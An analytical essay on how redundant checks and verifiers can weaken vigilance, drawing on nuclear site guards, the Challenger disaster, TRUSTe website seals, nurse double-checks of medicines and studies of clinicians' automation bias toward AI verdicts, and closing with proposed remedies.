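After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Any new guard might be working for the attackers, and one such insider could defeat several safeguards at once. Guards might also shirk, taking less care because they expect colleagues to notice whatever they miss. This risk doesn't arise with spare aircraft engines, because only people can relax when they know they have backup. Managers might overcompensate by taking greater risks because they feel protected.

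In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the psychologist Don Norman (2004) offers NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, but he has no evidence of how carefully anyone looked. The reviewers may instead have shared a blind spot.

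Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's examples of overcompensation, including the claim that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. That claim is disputed. Rodgers (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin*, estimated that the packaging cut children's deaths from aspirin by about a third.

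Sagan's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed a joint in its booster rocket, and engineers feared that the cold would stop the primary from sealing quickly. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster, supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold stiffened both rings. Other accounts emphasise pressure to launch, or rules under which NASA had come to accept growing risks as normal. One manager later confirmed in testimony that the backup ring was a factor in the decision, but we can't tell whether the managers would have insisted on a delay without it.

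In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another but objected that nobody had published data on how strongly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with three other assumptions. The table treats effectiveness as a guard's chance of stopping an attack and shows the chance that at least one guard would succeed.

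| Guards | Each extra guard costs the others 15 points | Costs them 15% | Costs them 5% | Effectiveness starts at 10% and grows by 20% per guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version implausible, since many sites employ large forces and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless. The last column reflects ways guards can make one another more effective. Some guards at American plants told interviewers they would probably run from attackers who outgunned them, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. With more guards, a site can also have two people present at every critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five.

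Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three effects in *How a System Backfires*. When each effect was simulated separately, only infiltrators could make security fall as a site hired more guards. Shirking wasted effort but didn't reduce security in the long run, and overcompensation didn't reduce it either. The result for shirking depends on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, so a large enough force always makes up for the shirking.

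Bunn suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks, which American sites already stage with weapons like those used in laser tag. But the guards know when they are being tested, which is when people are least likely to shirk. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to look for shirking, but a relying party can't use it to estimate how much to expect.

### Website trust seals

A seal can also fail because the people with the most to hide are the most eager to apply for it, a problem economists call adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for it among about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed seals vouching for their conduct.

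Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its programs gave a different email address to each web form they found and counted the messages that followed. They also used separate virtual computers to install the software that sites offered and scan it for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. A shopper who preferred sites with the seal would therefore have encountered more untrustworthy ones, even while checking each site as carefully as before.

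TRUSTe replied that the study didn't explain its assumptions and that SiteAdvisor tended to rate companies too harshly. It also said that two of the four untrustworthy sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a third had appeared on its list by mistake. Harsh ratings alone wouldn't explain the gap, because SiteAdvisor tested sites with and without seals in the same way. They could explain it if sites with seals had more features that could fail a test, but Edelman still found a gap, though a smaller one, when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

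TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change. Suppose such a seal costs $5,000. A well-known shop might gain only $4,000 from it, because most customers already trust the shop, while a dishonest one might gain $20,000, so only the dishonest shop has a reason to apply. If the verifier rejected 80% of dishonest applicants and kept their fees, the dishonest shop would gain $4,000 on average from applying, which is less than the fee.

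TRUSTe's seal kept its value for a while because early members such as Microsoft had given it a good reputation. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman judged earlier members by their later behaviour, so these figures are only a rough guide to the trend.

A competing privacy seal from BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local business bureau and undergo a detailed evaluation. Of the 287 sites in the sample with this seal, only three were untrustworthy. That result is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The evaluations were slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

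### Second checks on medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. If this made the first nurse careless enough, more errors would reach patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that in the best-known randomised trial, errors fell by 29%, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, when two nurses checked instead of one. Any extra carelessness was therefore too small to cancel the benefit. The trial's researchers nevertheless doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered to patients.

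*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked caught a planted error, compared with 2 of the 22 who single-checked. The difference favours double-checking, but with so few pairs it could be chance, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error.

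A much larger study found no benefit from compulsory checks. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. When the rules required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses if they did the check and 71 if they didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses and patients, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study counted any departure from the prescription or the hospital's rules as an error, and many were minor.

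This null result could mean that the first nurses became less careful, but it could equally mean that the second nurses caught almost no errors. The observers' notes support the second explanation better. The hospital wanted independent checks, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, but only 36 of the 3,563 compulsory checks were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse gave the other details such as the name of the drug. The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time and cost the hospital an estimated A$2.7 million a year.

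When a medicine didn't require a double-check, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses if they chose to do one and 37 if they didn't. They may have chosen to check the doses they felt unsure about, which would make the benefit larger than it looks. But nurses who had time for an optional check may have been working more carefully anyway.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls prompted checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague also led nurses to skip checks. They suggest that two checkers may each leave responsibility to the other, but researchers have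 often proposed this explanation and rarely measured it.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence of a benefit. Only one of the three good studies showed fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objected that weak evidence of a benefit isn't evidence that the checks don't work. Both points are fair. To find out whether a second check makes the first nurse careless, researchers would have to tell some randomly chosen nurses that a check will follow, and count their errors before the second nurse sees the dose.

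### People who rely on AI verdicts

Experiments with AI can measure vigilance more directly, because researchers can give people a wrong verdict and see whether they notice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

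If radiologists working alone would also have been correct about 80% of the time, this drop is large enough to make a verifier that passes 40% of false claims harmful. But no group worked without the ratings, so the ratings may have contributed to the 80%.

Experiments from 2025 found smaller effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI. Half received advice from ChatGPT with errors planted in three of six cases, and they scored 73%. The rest received advice without planted errors and scored 85%. Even if lost vigilance explained the entire gap, the effect would be well short of the 30 points needed in the example above, and some of the gap probably came from the good advice that the second group received.

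People may also lose skills they need when the AI isn't there. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, with 1,443 patients in total, and was not an experiment, so other changes may have contributed. A similar fall of about a fifth would take a relying party from catching 80% of false claims to catching 63%. A verifier would then do harm only if it passed more than 54% of them.

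The strongest evidence that less human checking can be safe comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and decided which scans needed two readers, which cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The final results, published in 2026, include the cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the readers had missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the AI group did at least about as well. The trial doesn't show that radiologists stayed equally alert, but any loss of alertness was too small to outweigh the software's help.

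### Hiding the first verdict

A second checker who hasn't seen the first verdict can't copy it. ISMP Canada explains that independent checking works best against slips that arise in one person's mind, because a colleague is unlikely to make the same slip at the same moment. It does little about a confusing label, which can mislead both people. The Sydney study had too few independent checks to test the remedy, which suggests that it is hard to apply on a busy ward.

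The evidence is better for people working with AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking them to give their own answer first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations, but they liked the designs less. A relying party that adopts one should expect staff to look for ways around it.

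### Naming one responsible person

If shirking happens because everyone expects somebody else to check, making one person accountable should reduce it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested a version of this idea in a simulated flight task. Participants made fewer errors from trusting the automation when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

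Giving the second checker a specific task may help more than a general duty to be careful. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. The improvement applied to the error named on the list, so checkers still need judgement to deal with unfamiliar problems.

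Responsibility can backfire if raising an objection creates extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. It may therefore be better to let the responsible person reject a claim and have somebody else correct it.

### Publishing the verifier's error rate

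A relying party that knows how many false claims a verifier passes can decide how much of its own checking to keep. Publishing error rates might also have discouraged shoppers from trusting TRUSTe's seal, if they had seen that 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Edelman proposed a weaker version of this, in which regulators would make seal providers publish complaints about the sites they certify.

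Someone independent of the verifier has to measure its error rate by checking the claims it approved. TRUSTe had found no complaint that required a change, so an error rate based on its own findings would have been close to zero.
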